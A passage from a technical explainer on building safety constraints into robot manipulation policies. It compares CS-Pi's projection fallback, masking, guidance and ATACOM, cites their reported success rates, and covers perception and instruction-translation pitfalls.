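CS-Pi can also handle preferences, such as keeping the gripper upright, by replacing the projection with a step that weighs the preference against the distance moved. In simulation it met both the position and orientation targets in 65.6% of attempts, compared with 6.7% for the best guidance setting. However, peak joint acceleration was about 14 times as high as under the policy alone.

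### Built-in constraint or filter?

CS-Pi's constraint is built in, by the definition in the section on projection, if the fallback projection is exact, because every executed chunk is then in the safe set whatever the network's weights are. Masking meets the definition for the next move if its motion model is correct and at least one move remains unmasked. Guidance does not meet it, and neither does rejection with a limited number of draws.

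In CS-Pi, this guarantee comes entirely from the check and the fallback projection, which an engineer could verify without examining the policy, as with a filter. The repetitions affect only how useful the safe actions are. They require access to the policy's internal sampling process, whereas a conventional filter needs only the finished action.

In practice, it matters more whether the policy was trained with the constraint. In the experiments by Yun and colleagues and by Bagci and Bi, policies did better when they were trained with the correction in place. A pretrained policy has not adapted to the constraint that a new glass imposes, but the user can add or remove that constraint at any time.

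ATACOM can be used during training or added afterwards. In the experiments described earlier, policies learned with it in place. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (Tölle, Gruner and colleagues, 2025) instead applies it to the actions of already trained policies, without any training for safety. This works because ATACOM can largely preserve the meaning of each action.

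On a real Franka arm, π0 (the predecessor of π0.5) often hit the table or knocked over obstacles. With ATACOM, all trajectories were safe. The average time to complete a task rose from 23 to 25 seconds. The success rate fell noticeably only on the hardest task, and it rose on the easiest because the arm no longer hit the table and could grasp the fruit better.

A layer applied after the policy can also react faster than the policy. Tölle and colleagues ran the policy at about 15 decisions a second and recalculated ATACOM's correction 60 times a second. CS-Pi instead checks a whole chunk of actions in advance. A safe chunk can still leave the robot with no safe continuation, and Bhattacharya and colleagues state that their method cannot recover from this.

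### Before the constraint reaches the policy

All these methods start from a predefined safe set. In their June 2026 survey of robotic manipulation, Kim and colleagues find that formal guarantees hold only within an explicit model and set of constraints. The proof that an exact projection lands in the safe set gives such a guarantee. CS-Pi's 55% success rate on the real arm is empirical evidence, which applies to the tested scenes and does not cover rare hazards.

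The form of a policy's output determines which constraints a designer can impose. Masking requires discrete actions or tokens, while continuous action chunks are better suited to projection, resampling or filtering. If the policy writes a program, a designer can inspect its commands before the robot runs them. A rule may also have to be translated from an instruction into a plan and then into a trajectory, and each translation can lose information that the next stage needs.

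Perception introduces further errors. For CS-Pi, a depth camera measured the obstacles once per attempt, and the scene had to stay still afterward. The camera saw only the front of each object, so the software added a mirrored copy of the visible half to estimate the rest. A vision-language model selected which object to grasp and which to ignore. If it marked a glass as something to ignore, the arm could hit the glass even though the projection was mathematically correct. Tölle and colleagues drew the boxes around objects by hand to make their tests reliable.

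Kim and colleagues warn that translating an instruction into rules that are too strict can leave no possible solution, while rules that omit something obvious to a person allow a plan that is formally correct but unsafe. Even a short instruction can require several kinds of constraint. To "insert gently", for example, the robot has to recognize when contact begins, limit its force and yield by the right amount, none of which is specified by a set of collision-free positions.
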